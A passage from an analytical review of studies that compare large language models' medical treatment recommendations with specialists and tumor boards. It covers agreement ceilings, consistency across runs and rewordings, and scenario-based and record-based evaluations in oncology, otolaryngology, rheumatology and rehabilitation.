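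Specialists may also disagree because they lack information. Palazzo, Sauvanet and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of needle-based confocal laser endomicroscopy on the therapeutic management*, asked five specialists to choose between surgery, monitoring and no further action for 206 patients with a pancreatic cyst. Although the five had agreed beforehand which treatment should follow each diagnosis, they all made the same choice for only 62 patients (30 percent) when they had just the usual ultrasound and fluid sample. Fleiss' kappa was 0.36.

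At least 15 days later, the specialists reviewed the same patients in a new order. This time they also had the report of an added imaging test that uses a tiny microscope, passed through a needle, to view the cyst's inner wall. All five agreed on 112 patients (54 percent), and kappa rose to 0.64. The majority's choice changed for 58 patients, so the number of matches for a model could have differed greatly depending on which set of decisions the researchers used.

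Palazzo and colleagues claim only that agreement rose, because surgeons had removed few of the cysts and most of the diagnoses were never confirmed. The specialists had also attended a briefing on the new test's accuracy, which may have encouraged them to defer to its report. Still, the result suggests that a case summary with little detail limits how much any of its readers can agree.

Whole tumor boards can differ even more. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent the records and scans of five patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as fat and muscle, to the boards of 21 specialist centers in Germany and Austria. The most popular plan for each patient had the support of 3, 13, 7, 11 and 2 boards, respectively. For the fifth patient, who had a tumor behind the knee, the boards produced 18 different plans, including one for amputation.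 Yet the boards rated their own internal consensus at 9.5 out of 10 on average, so strong agreement within a board is evidently poor evidence that another board would agree with it.

Some of the plans differed only in the order of treatments or in whether they included heat therapy. When Roohani and colleagues ignored those differences, median support for the most popular plan rose from 33 to 48 percent. A model that gave one plan per patient could match at most 36 of the 105 board recommendations (34 percent) if those differences counted, and 50 (48 percent) if they didn't.

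Specialists seem to agree much more when grading a treatment plan than when writing one. In *When AI joins the table*, two sarcoma experts graded ChatGPT-4o's answers to tumor board cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 across 607 ratings. Two reviewers on one project are also more likely than 21 hospitals to share a standard.

### When specialists depart from the guideline

Specialists can disagree even when a guideline exists, because they don't always follow it. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, gave 12 multiple-choice scenarios to 201 Greek endocrinologists. For a 60-year-old woman with a 7 mm thyroid cancer, 47 percent would have removed the whole thyroid, while 31 percent chose active surveillance, the answer most consistent with the guidelines. The most popular answer departed from the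 guidelines in six scenarios according to the published percentages, but in five according to the paper's text.

A chatbot that always gave the most popular answer would have agreed with the average endocrinologist 55 percent of the time, the highest score possible. One that always followed the guidelines, choosing the more popular option where they allowed two, would have scored 42 percent. In April 2024, Gemini scored 37 percent and ChatGPT 24 percent. These scores look less bad against the 55 percent maximum, and a low score could partly reflect good adherence to the guidelines. ChatGPT gave a guideline-consistent answer in eight scenarios but the endocrinologists' most popular answer in only two.

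### Working out the ceiling

The limits so far come from counting votes, which doesn't require knowing which treatment was right. If each question does have a right answer, agreement between specialists can also be used to estimate how often they find it. Suppose two specialists make yes-or-no decisions, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

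agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = ½ [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

If two specialists agree on 90 percent of decisions, the probability p that each is right is 0.947. A perfect model would score about 95 percent when compared with either one, because it would lose a point whenever that specialist was wrong.

The same reasoning can correct an imperfect model's score. If the model is right with probability m, and its mistakes are unrelated to the specialist's, then:

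score = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

GPT-4 matched the Italian tumor board on 76 percent of its radiotherapy decisions. Nobody measured how often a second board would have agreed with the first, but if they had agreed 90 percent of the time, the share of decisions the model got right, m, would be about (0.76 − 0.053) / (0.947 − 0.053) = 0.79. Most of the model's disagreements with the board would then still be the model's mistakes.

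The correction grows quickly as specialists agree less. If they agreed on only 70 percent of decisions, each would be right 82 percent of the time, and a model that agreed with a specialist 76 percent of the time would be right about 91 percent of the time. Comparing a model with a panel raises the highest score it could get by always being right. If three specialists are each right 95 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 99 percent of the time.

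If a model and the specialists make mistakes independently, the agreement score understates the model's accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves more generally that a model's score against combined human labels gives a lower bound on its true accuracy.

In practice, specialists' mistakes are probably correlated. They may have trained at the same hospital or read the same incomplete summary. If e is each specialist's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

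disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

If specialists agree with each other 90 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each specialist is wrong about 11 percent of the time (e = 0.113). A perfect model would therefore agree with a specialist only 89 percent of the time, slightly less than specialists agree with each other, and a model that shared their mistakes could score higher than the perfect one.

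The model may also make some of the same mistakes as the specialists, perhaps because it learned from the same textbooks. On a yes-or-no question, its agreement score can differ from its true accuracy by at most the specialist's error rate, in either direction. If the specialist is wrong 11 percent of the time, a model with an agreement score of 76 percent could have a true accuracy anywhere from 65 to 87 percent. Its accuracy would be 65 percent if it repeated every mistake the specialist made, and 87 percent if it repeated none of them. Agreement between specialists can't show which figure is closer to the truth. That would require an independent check, such as the laboratory results in the MYCIN study.

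A model can agree with specialists more closely than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two raters whose judgments contained a lot of chance variation. The raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while a simple model trained on their labels reached about 0.35 with them because it had learned the pattern behind their judgments without reproducing the chance variation. The orthodontic study had a similar result: ChatGPT matched individual orthodontists 74 percent of the time, while they matched each other 62 percent of the time.

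The simulated model could fall below the raters' agreement if Richie and colleagues withheld information that the raters used. Many treatment studies withhold such information by giving the model only a case summary.

All these formulas assume that one answer is right. For some of the sarcoma patients, several plans may have been equally good. If so, p has no clear meaning, and only the limits from counting votes still apply.

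### Asking a model the same question again

For *The imitation game* (2025), Li, Kalisa and colleagues gave four models the five sarcoma cases in February 2025. They asked each model about each case 21 times, to match the number of boards. The table shows the share of boards, or of a model's 21 answers, that favored the most common plan.

| Patient | 21 boards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
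|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 100% | 62% | 29% | 43% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| 4 | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 48% |

Claude never changed its plan for any patient, but its plan was the boards' most common recommendation for only three of the five. For the first patient, it recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery in all 21 runs, a plan no board had suggested. Li and colleagues describe the overall alignment as suboptimal, but Claude's plans matched 32 of the 105 board recommendations, and the highest possible score with one fixed plan per patient was 36. Llama was almost as repeatable, but its usual plans matched only 14. Run-to-run agreement is therefore very weak evidence that specialists would approve of the answer.

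However, low run-to-run agreement limits how well a model can score against specialists. On average across the five patients, o1's most common plan accounted for 59 percent of its answers. Even if a board had chosen that plan for every patient, a study that asked o1 once per patient would have found 59 percent agreement on average. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove much of this limit, but doctors and patients who ask only once would still get less consistent advice.

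One cause of the variation is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Li and colleagues set it to zero for every model except o1, which didn't allow it. DeepSeek-R1's answers still varied widely, but they had to use that model through a third-party app, which may not have applied the setting as intended.

*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) found large differences between models at a temperature of zero. Only 27.5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 120 exercise prescriptions were unique texts, while GPT-4.1 varied its wording but kept the meaning consistent. Repeat tests should therefore compare the recommended treatments and ignore changes in wording.

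Newer models still give inconsistent answers. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts to 14 deployments of commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5. None returned the same output each time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. The task was assessing medical device documents, so the rate could differ for treatment advice.

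Models can nevertheless vary less than doctors. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the models' ratings had a median standard deviation of 0.40 to 0.55, depending on the scenario, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians. As with Claude and the sarcoma patients, the narrower spread is not evidence that the models were right.

### Rewording the case

A model might give the same answer every time it sees a case and still change its advice when someone describes the same patient differently. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) with triage, the decision about how much care a patient needs. They had GPT-4o rewrite cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain. One rewritten message begins "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

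Physicians and five older models (GPT-4o and four open models) answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. The reference standard was the majority vote of three physicians on the original wording. The physicians, mostly generalists, agreed with each other 92.7 percent of the time on the original cases, with a kappa of 0.84. Agreement was much higher than in the sarcoma trial, but these questions were broader and had only two possible answers. If physicians agree with each other 92.7 percent of the time, the average physician should match the majority of three about 96 percent of the time. The paper reports 90.5 percent, so the 92.7 and 90.5 percent figures probably come from different calculations.

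Because a rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
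| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

MedGemma looks stable, but it was right only 74 percent of the time on the original wording. Accuracy also varied with the kind of rewrite, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 98.2 to 95.2 percent when the rewrite changed the patient's gender, and from 96.0 to 86.6 percent when it made the patient sound uncertain.

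The comparison favours physicians because it includes only the cases in which their majority answer didn't change, which makes them appear steady almost by definition. The models' losses of accuracy are better evidence, because Gourabathina and colleagues ran each model three times per case and used the majority answer, which removes some of the run-to-run variation. A loss of accuracy can still understate how often the advice changed. If rewording turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same even though 20 patients had received different advice.

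### Changing the model version

Companies regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, so the same question may go to a different system a few months later. Effraimidis and colleagues gave three chatbots their 12 thyroid scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in four scenarios, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Guideline-consistent answers rose from eight to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from five to six for Gemini.

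It is hard to know how much of this came from new versions, because the paper reports no repeated runs on either date. If a chatbot gave its usual answer 80 percent of the time and a single alternative the rest of the time, two queries on the same day would differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time, or in about four of 12 scenarios. ChatGPT's four changes could therefore have occurred without any update. Chance alone is a less likely explanation for Gemini's seven, since even choosing between two answers with equal odds in every scenario would produce only six changes on average. Google had also replaced Gemini 1.0 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro between the two dates.

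Researchers could separate chance variation from the effect of the new version by asking each question several times on both dates, with the wording fixed. A larger difference between the dates than within each date would suggest that the new version changed the answers. Among treatment studies, one in neuro-oncology repeated its questions after 30 days, and another used three runs of GPT-5.4.

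## Written scenarios rated by specialists

In a scenario study, researchers write clinical questions or patient descriptions, collect answers from a model and from specialists, and often ask other specialists to rate both. These studies are cheap, and everyone can work from the same text. The 2023 study of ChatGPT's advice on sialendoscopy is a useful example because it is short and prints both sets of answers.

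### Six questions about salivary glands

A stone in a salivary duct makes the gland swell painfully at meals. According to *Efficacy of the combined approach in treating major salivary gland stones*, surgeons can take out loose stones up to about 5 mm through the fine scope used in sialendoscopy. For larger stones with severe symptoms, they historically considered removing part or all of the gland, at the risk of nerve damage.

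Chiesa-Estomba and colleagues wrote six one-sentence questions about the most common problems at three clinics. Two concern the submandibular gland, under the jaw, and two the parotid gland, in front of the ear. They put the questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in May 2023 and emailed them to ten sialendoscopy specialists. Ten other specialists rated the answers. In the table, a rating of 3 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 4 means "agree".

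| Problem | ChatGPT's list, in order | Experts' list, in order | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submandibular stone over 1 cm | Gland removal; stone removal through the mouth | Stone removal through the mouth; gland removal; shock waves | 3 |
| Submandibular stone of 3 mm | Conservative care; endoscopy; shock waves; gland removal | Endoscopy; conservative care | 4 |
| Parotid stone over 1 cm | Gland removal; stone removal through the mouth | Combined approach through the face; endoscopy; shock waves | 3 |
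| Parotid stone of 3 mm | Endoscopy; shock waves; combined approach through the face | Endoscopy; conservative care | 3 |
| Inflammation after radioactive iodine | Symptom relief; anti-inflammatory drugs; lemon or candies; saliva-stimulating drugs; endoscopy | Symptom relief; endoscopy; saliva stimulation, including drugs | 4 |
| Narrowed duct | Conservative care if mild or moderate; widening or a stent; endoscopy; gland removal | Endoscopy with widening and a stent; endoscopy with widening; non-surgical care if mild or moderate | 4 |

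ChatGPT's first choice matched the experts' first choice for two of the six problems (33 percent), the small parotid stone and the inflammation after radioactive iodine. If the experts' first choice counts as a match anywhere on ChatGPT's list, agreement rises to five of the six (83 percent). With only six problems, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for first-choice agreement runs from 4 to 78 percent.

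The two answers with a matching first choice have the same average rating, 3.5, as the four without one. The answer on the large parotid stone got a neutral 3 although the two lists have no treatment in common, and the answer on the small parotid stone got the same rating although both lists begin with endoscopy. All six ratings are whole numbers, which would be rare if they were averages of ten people's ratings, and Chiesa-Estomba and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ten ratings.

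ChatGPT ranked gland removal first for both large stones. It listed removal for four of the six problems, while the experts listed it for one, as their second choice. Chiesa-Estomba and colleagues play down the differences in order because ChatGPT's answers still included gland-sparing options. But for the large submandibular stone, the disagreement is mostly about order, and a patient given ChatGPT's first choice would lose a gland that the experts' first choice would spare.

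Published practice gives the experts some support. *Parotid gland sialolithiasis*, a review, pools data on 1,559 patients with parotid stones. About half had the stone removed through the mouth or face with the help of a scope, and 36 percent had shock wave treatment. The review's figures include no gland removals, though it may have covered only gland-sparing treatments. The figures also support ChatGPT's second option, removal through the mouth. The stones in the scope-assisted group averaged 7.8 mm, somewhat smaller than the one in the question.

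ChatGPT's answer on the narrowed duct is easier to defend. It put conservative care first, but only for mild or moderate cases, and the experts limited their third option to the same cases. The question doesn't give the severity, so ChatGPT and the experts might have recommended the same treatment for the same patient. Endoscopy is also less reliable for narrowed ducts. *Update on salivary gland surgery* cites a pooled success rate of 56 percent, compared with 90 percent for stones.

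All twenty specialists performed sialendoscopy, so they were probably more inclined than other surgeons to save the gland. A panel from hospitals without the equipment might have rated ChatGPT's answers on the large stones more highly.

### Counting the alternatives

Chiesa-Estomba and colleagues also compared the number of treatments on each list, reporting a mean of 3.33 for ChatGPT and 2.6 for the experts (p = 0.286). ChatGPT's lists contain 2, 4, 2, 3, 5 and 4 treatments, and the experts' lists contain 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3. The experts' mean is therefore 2.67, which the paper gives as 2.6.

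Because both sources answered the same questions, the right test is a paired one, which uses the difference on each question. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 1, 2 and 1. Their mean is 0.667 and their standard deviation is 1.366, so:

t = 0.667 / (1.366 / √6) = 1.195

With six pairs, this gives the published p-value of 0.286. The published 95 percent confidence interval, −0.385 to 1.320, is inconsistent with this test because its center is 0.47, not the mean difference. The correct interval is −0.77 to 2.10.

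The published limits do fit Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Here d is 0.49, and JASP, the statistics program the researchers used, can print an interval for it next to the test, so the mistake would be easy to make. If that is what happened, a reader would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT offers at most 1.3 more treatments per question than the experts, while the data are consistent with as many as 2.1.

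With six questions and this much variation, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if ChatGPT offered about two more treatments per question. If the true difference were the observed 0.67, the chance would be about one in six, and raising it to 80 percent would take about 35 questions. The p-value is therefore very weak evidence that the two sources offer the same number of treatments.

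The count also depends on how treatments are grouped. For the inflammation after radioactive iodine, ChatGPT listed anti-inflammatory drugs separately from symptom relief, and lemon or candies separately from saliva-stimulating drugs. The experts' list has all forms of saliva stimulation on one line. Grouping ChatGPT's five items in the same way leaves three, which lowers its mean count to 3.0 and halves the difference between the two sources.

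The experts and ChatGPT also had different tasks. The experts' questionnaire included all the potential treatments, while ChatGPT had to produce its own. Chiesa-Estomba and colleagues don't explain how they turned ten experts' replies into one ordered list. If each expert had named only one treatment and the researchers had kept every treatment with at least two votes, the merged list could still have contained three treatments. The mean of 2.67 therefore describes the merged lists and doesn't measure how many alternatives a single specialist would give a patient.

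### What the ratings measured

The experts' average rating of 4.1 is a more useful benchmark for ChatGPT's 3.4 than a perfect 5, since even the experts' merged lists fell well short of 5. But those lists pooled the judgment of ten people, while ChatGPT's rating was for a single set of answers, so one expert's answers might also have scored below 4.1.

The paper doesn't make clear exactly what the raters judged. The methods section describes rating how well ChatGPT and the first ten experts agreed, which would produce one score for both, but the results list separate scores for each side. The paper reports a mean of 3.4 and a lowest score of 2 for ChatGPT, but the ratings for individual questions average 3.5 and include no 2. It also reports that the experts scored higher than ChatGPT on half of the questions and the same on the other half, but readers can't check this because it prints only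 one rating per question.

The paper also doesn't mention blinding. If the raters knew which list came from ChatGPT, their opinion of chatbots could have widened or narrowed the 0.7-point difference. Other studies report what their raters knew. In *Large language models in sports injury care*, which tests GPT-4o and GPT-5, the researchers told the five orthopedic specialists that AI had written the answers but put each model's answers on a separate form. The raters could still favor or penalize AI in general, but they had no direct comparison between the two models.

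### Two sets of ear, nose and throat cases

*Exploring the role of ChatGPT in clinical decision-making in otorhinolaryngology* (2024) compares an older version of ChatGPT with five specialists on 20 cases inspired by real ones. ChatGPT's mean score for diagnosis and management was 4.4 out of 5, and the specialists' was 4.91.

ChatGPT lost an average of 0.6 points per case, nearly seven times the specialists' average loss of 0.09. Its lowest score was 1, while the specialists' lowest was 3. ChatGPT's standard deviation of 1.2 is large for a mean so near the top of the scale, which suggests that most of its answers got full marks and a few were very poor.

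The researchers then presented all 20 cases to ChatGPT again. Five answers (25 percent) changed, and the mean score fell by 0.25 to 4.15. If the other 15 answers kept their scores, the five new answers scored one point lower on average than those they replaced, so the change in the mean is a poor measure of how much the advice changed. Five changes in 20 cases are compatible with a true rate of change anywhere from 9 to 49 percent.

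In *Diagnostic and Management Applications of ChatGPT in Structured Otolaryngology Clinical Scenarios* (Qu, Qureshi and colleagues, 2023), eleven surgeons and other specialists at one hospital rated GPT-4's treatment plans for 20 vignettes. The median rating was 5 out of 5, which requires only that at least half of the ratings were 5. ChatGPT's scores in the other study probably also had a median of 5, despite the answer that scored 1, so this result may not be as much better as it looks.

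The vignettes were also fairly easy, with a median difficulty rating of 2 out of 5 from the same specialists. Qu and colleagues designed them to resemble examination questions and drew on textbooks, question banks and their own experience, so GPT-4 may have seen similar questions in training. The survey included no human treatment plans, so we don't know how the specialists would have rated a colleague's plan. The sialendoscopy study, despite its faults, included that comparison.

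Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five possible diagnoses and then for a treatment plan for the most likely one. Plans tended to get lower ratings when the list of diagnoses was also rated poorly. A scenario that starts with the diagnosis, as the salivary gland questions do, removes this source of error, so it can make treatment advice look better than it would be for an undiagnosed patient.

### Rheum2Guide

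*Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients* (Labinsky, Nagler and colleagues, 2024) is a more careful comparison, based on 20 vignettes about invented patients with diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. In February 2024, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of rheumatologists in Würzburg for a first-line treatment plan and a second-line plan to use if the first failed. Four rheumatologists from other centers then chose the plan they preferred, without knowing who had written it.

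| Raters' preferred plan | Board | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Fleiss' kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line | 63 of 80 | 11 of 80 | 6 of 80 | −0.03 |
| Second-line | 47 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 18 of 80 | 0.24 |

Across first-line and second-line treatment, the raters preferred the board's plan in 69 percent of choices. For first-line treatment, there was no patient for whom most raters preferred a model's plan. For second-line treatment, most raters preferred a model's plan for four patients, and the raters tied on another seven.

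The raters broadly agreed that the board's first-line plans were better, but not on which patients were the exceptions. They chose those plans so often that chance alone would produce about 64 percent agreement, and the kappa of −0.03 implies that two raters actually agreed about 63 percent of the time. Labinsky and colleagues treat this kappa as a sign of notable disagreement, but it is another instance of the kappa paradox. For second-line plans, kappa was higher even though the raters agreed only about 57 percent of the time.

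Blinding probably worked less well than it appears to have, because raters who had used a chatbot could have guessed from the length which plans came from one. The board's plans had a median length of 217 characters, compared with 1,352 for GPT-3.5 and 2,275 for GPT-4. The raters still judged the board's plans more complete, giving them a median of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for GPT-3.5 and 3.0 for GPT-4. This may be because the board more often included the drugs that should accompany a treatment, such as antibiotics to prevent infection.

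Some of the models' mistakes were serious. GPT-4 recommended baricitinib, an arthritis drug, to a patient with breast cancer and a blood clot in a deep vein, despite the European Medicines Agency's advice on such patients. In another case, a patient with a clotting disorder had developed a clot while taking the blood thinner apixaban. The models recommended continuing apixaban, but all four raters preferred the board's decision to switch to an older type of blood thinner.

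Where the models recommended changing the main drug, the board sometimes made a smaller adjustment, such as raising the dose of a drug the patient was already taking or injecting a steroid into a joint. It also questioned one diagnosis, suggesting that drug abuse might explain an unusual blood test. Labinsky and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that both models produced "safe, high-quality treatment plans". The median safety ratings, 3.75 for each model and 4.25 for the board, give that claim some support, but the baricitinib recommendation is hard to reconcile with it.

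### Experts and junior doctors

The choice of raters can affect a score as much as the choice of cases. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's recommendations for systematic treatment decisions*, gave GPT-4 written summaries of 12 real patients whose head and neck cancer had returned or spread. Six experts and ten junior doctors rated the model's treatment advice from 0 to 100. The paper dates the model to February 2023, which can't be right because OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

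The experts' agreement with the advice averaged 76.8, and the junior doctors' satisfaction with it averaged 80.4. The difference is small, and the two groups answered differently worded questions. The experts' ratings were much more consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.30 for the junior doctors.

Everyone completed the questionnaire twice, more than a month apart. The junior doctors gave almost the same ratings both times, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.96, so carelessness can't explain why they differed from each other. They seem to have had consistent but different ideas of good advice. A study with only two or three junior raters could therefore have reported quite a different average.

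Another explanation for the experts' closer agreement is that four of the six belonged to the tumor board whose decisions served as the reference standard, so they were partly comparing GPT-4's advice with their own earlier decisions. Including two experts from another hospital was useful, but Yan and colleagues report the results for all six together.

A score of 77 is also hard to interpret when the advice contains so many options. The researchers had asked for the best treatment strategy, but GPT-4 listed possible surgery, drugs, supportive care and clinical trials, and recommended a discussion with a tumor board instead of choosing one treatment. An expert could agree with nearly all of this and still not know which treatment GPT-4 would choose. GPT-4 also suggested the same local treatments for tumors of different extent, and Yan and colleagues found that it took too little account of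 earlier treatment.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results are outdated because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have done much better in some scenario studies. *Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine* (Cao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in August 2025 on 48 cases from a Chinese casebook. Six rehabilitation specialists rated the models' plans and the casebook's solutions in random order, without knowing the source of each.

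| | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.14 |
| GPT-5 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.69 |
| Casebook experts | 3.56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.50 |

Grok 4 also scored higher than the casebook on safety (4.46 to 3.56) and on how well the plan suited the individual patient (4.32 to 3.49). In Rheum2Guide, by contrast, blinded specialists clearly preferred the human plans. Better models are probably part of the reason for the change, but the human plans were also written under different conditions. The Würzburg board answered the same prompts as the models, whereas the casebook's experts wrote their solutions for readers of a book and never saw the instructions or the rating criteria. They may have left out routine measures that they would have ordered for a patient, while the models were told to write a full plan with goals and methods.

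Cao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the case descriptions, put the experts' solutions into a standard format and translate both into English. They checked its output item by item and removed phrasing typical of the model, so obvious errors are unlikely. But Gemini still helped prepare the human plans that its own were compared with.

The four raters of the Chinese versions agreed less closely than the published intraclass correlation of 0.71 for the total score suggests. That figure is for the average of all four raters' scores, and for a single rater it would be about 0.38. The experts did come first on one extra measure, the use of traditional Chinese medicine, with 2.31 points to Grok 4's 1.77. Nobody had told the models to include it, so the result mostly reflects what each side assumed normal treatment to be.

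Multiple-choice scenarios avoid the problem of comparing long lists, because every answer is a single option. In the study based on the St. Gallen breast cancer conference, Oseledchyk and colleagues found that four models from mid-2025 chose the experts' most popular answer 54 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for random guessing. On questions with two options, the models scored 65 percent, which was not significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. On questions with five or more options, they scored 43 percent, while guessing would have scored 19 percent. Raw agreement scores would therefore make the models look best on the questions where they had least clearly outperformed guessing.

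The researchers also counted how often a model chose either of the experts' two most popular answers, leaving out the two-option questions. This raised agreement to between 77 and 89 percent. They asked each question only once, and all four models chose the same answer on 29 of the 81 questions, so the researchers warn against using the scores to rank the models. Companies have since replaced or retired all four models.

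*Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* covers slightly newer models, though it concerns diagnosis and testing more than treatment. Three specialists rated answers to ten vignettes on a seven-point scale. The median was 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.2 and 5.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. As in the study by Qu and colleagues, the specialists rated no human answers alongside these, so we can't tell whether Claude did better than a specialist would have. The statistical tests also treat each model's 30 ratings as independent, though they come from only ten vignettes, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

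In the orthodontic study by Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, the even newer GPT-5.5 Thinking scored well, but it chose from a fixed set of answers rather than writing a treatment plan.

### Knowing the treatments and choosing one

Scenario studies are good at showing whether a model knows which treatments exist for a condition. Even GPT-3.5 named the sialendoscopy experts' first choice for five of six problems, though it was much worse at ranking that choice first. Yan and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap, with experts rating GPT-4's knowledge of the subject at 84.7 out of 100 and their agreement with its advice at 76.8.

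Studies based on real patients' records suggest that treatment is harder for models than the steps before it. *Can chatbots enhance the management of pediatric sialadenitis in clinical practice?* (Maniaci, Lazzeroni and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on the records of 49 children with inflamed salivary glands. Its main diagnosis was accurate in 79 percent of ratings, but its treatment plan was "pertinent and essential" in only 29 percent. That standard was strict, so plans that fell short of it were not necessarily harmful. ChatGPT also proposed 111 further tests, compared with the doctors' 60.

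The gap appears smaller in newer models. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, which uses real ear cases, ChatGPT 5.0 got full marks for diagnosis in 72 percent of cases and for planning tests and treatment in 64 percent. Gemini 3.0 got full marks in 82 and 78 percent.

A written scenario can't test all the judgment a real patient requires, because its writer has already decided which facts matter. The salivary gland questions give a stone's size and position, but not the patient's age, how bad the symptoms are, whether an earlier treatment failed or how the patient feels about surgery. Cao and colleagues left out cases that depended heavily on scans or certain laboratory results, because they wanted to test reasoning from text. A doctor seeing a real patient has to find the relevant facts before weighing them, and may discover that the first description was wrong.

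Specialists sometimes refuse to choose a treatment from a written description. In 17 of the 40 orthodontic scenarios, the panel answered that nobody could decide between aligners and braces without examining the patient.

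## Comparison with past treatment decisions

Most studies comparing chatbots with tumor boards use real patients whom a board has already discussed. Researchers summarize each patient's record without the board's decision, ask a model for a recommendation and compare it with that decision. This design takes little work because the reference standard is already in the files. The patients also have other illnesses and incomplete tests, which invented cases often leave out.

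### Agreement by type of cancer

The 31 studies in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their results vary enormously.

| Cancer | Reported agreement |
|---|---|
| Breast (11 studies) | 16–94% |
| Head and neck (6 studies) | 72–96% for the first treatment with newer models, 38% for second-line treatment |
| Gynecologic | 98% for a team of models playing different specialists, about 88% for one model |
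| Prostate | 93% |
| Lung | 76% |
| Brain | 76% |
| Sarcoma (2 studies) | 20–60% for complex cases |
| Kidney | 13% for invasive procedures |

The review describes a "complexity gap" in which models agree with boards on common cancers that have step-by-step guidelines, but agree less as cases become rarer or more complicated. This is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Agreement scores for breast cancer alone cover most of the range. The low breast cancer scores came from older models, while the 94 percent came from GPT-4o with a structured prompt and the hospital's own protocols. One of the two sarcoma studies used the five patients on whom the 21 boards had disagreed widely.

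The review also describes the 76 percent result for lung cancer as "good overall concordance" in a table, but lists it in the text among the examples of declining reliability.

The studies also scored agreement differently. Only four of the 31 separated minor disagreements from clinically important ones, so in the rest a small change in dose could count the same as a missed operation. Eight studies blinded their raters, and nine repeated their questions. The reviewers acknowledge that they compared different studies, and that nobody had varied case complexity while keeping everything else fixed. A comparison within one study, with the same model, prompt and scoring, is a better test.

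### GPT-5.4 and the guideline

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, published in November 2026, allows a comparison with past treatment decisions. It concerns the choice of treatment after surgery for 30 patients at a German hospital, ten each with pancreatic, stomach and colorectal cancer.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the guideline documents but no web access. They ran each case three times, on different days, and took the majority answer. A surgical oncologist wrote the reference recommendations using the guideline in force when the board met.

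Full agreement required the same main treatment and the same details, such as drug class and the order of treatments. A difference only in these details was a minor deviation. A different main treatment, or no definite recommendation where the guideline gave one, was a major deviation.

GPT-5.4 fully followed the German guideline for 21 of the 30 patients (70 percent; exact 95 percent confidence interval, 51 to 85 percent), with four minor and five major deviations. The tumor board also followed the guideline for 21 patients. Both followed it for 17 patients, GPT-5.4 alone for four, the board alone for four, and neither for five.

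| | Board followed guideline | Board departed from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model followed guideline** | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| **Model departed from it** | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | 21 | 9 | 30 |

If the departures were unrelated, we would expect the model and the board both to depart from the guideline for 9 × 9 / 30 = 2.7 patients, but both did so for five. An overlap of five or more would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so this is only suggestive. The severity of the model's deviations adds some evidence. Only one of its five major deviations was for a patient for whom the board had followed the guideline, so the other four must be among the five patients for whom both departed from it.

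A study that used only the guideline as its standard would have counted all five as serious errors by the model. The board's decisions make four of them harder to judge. The board may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline, but the model may have departed for different reasons or in a different direction. The table shows whether each source followed the guideline, not whether they chose the same treatment. If the guideline gave one answer per patient, the model and the board fully agreed on 17 to 22 patients, or 57 to 73 percent.

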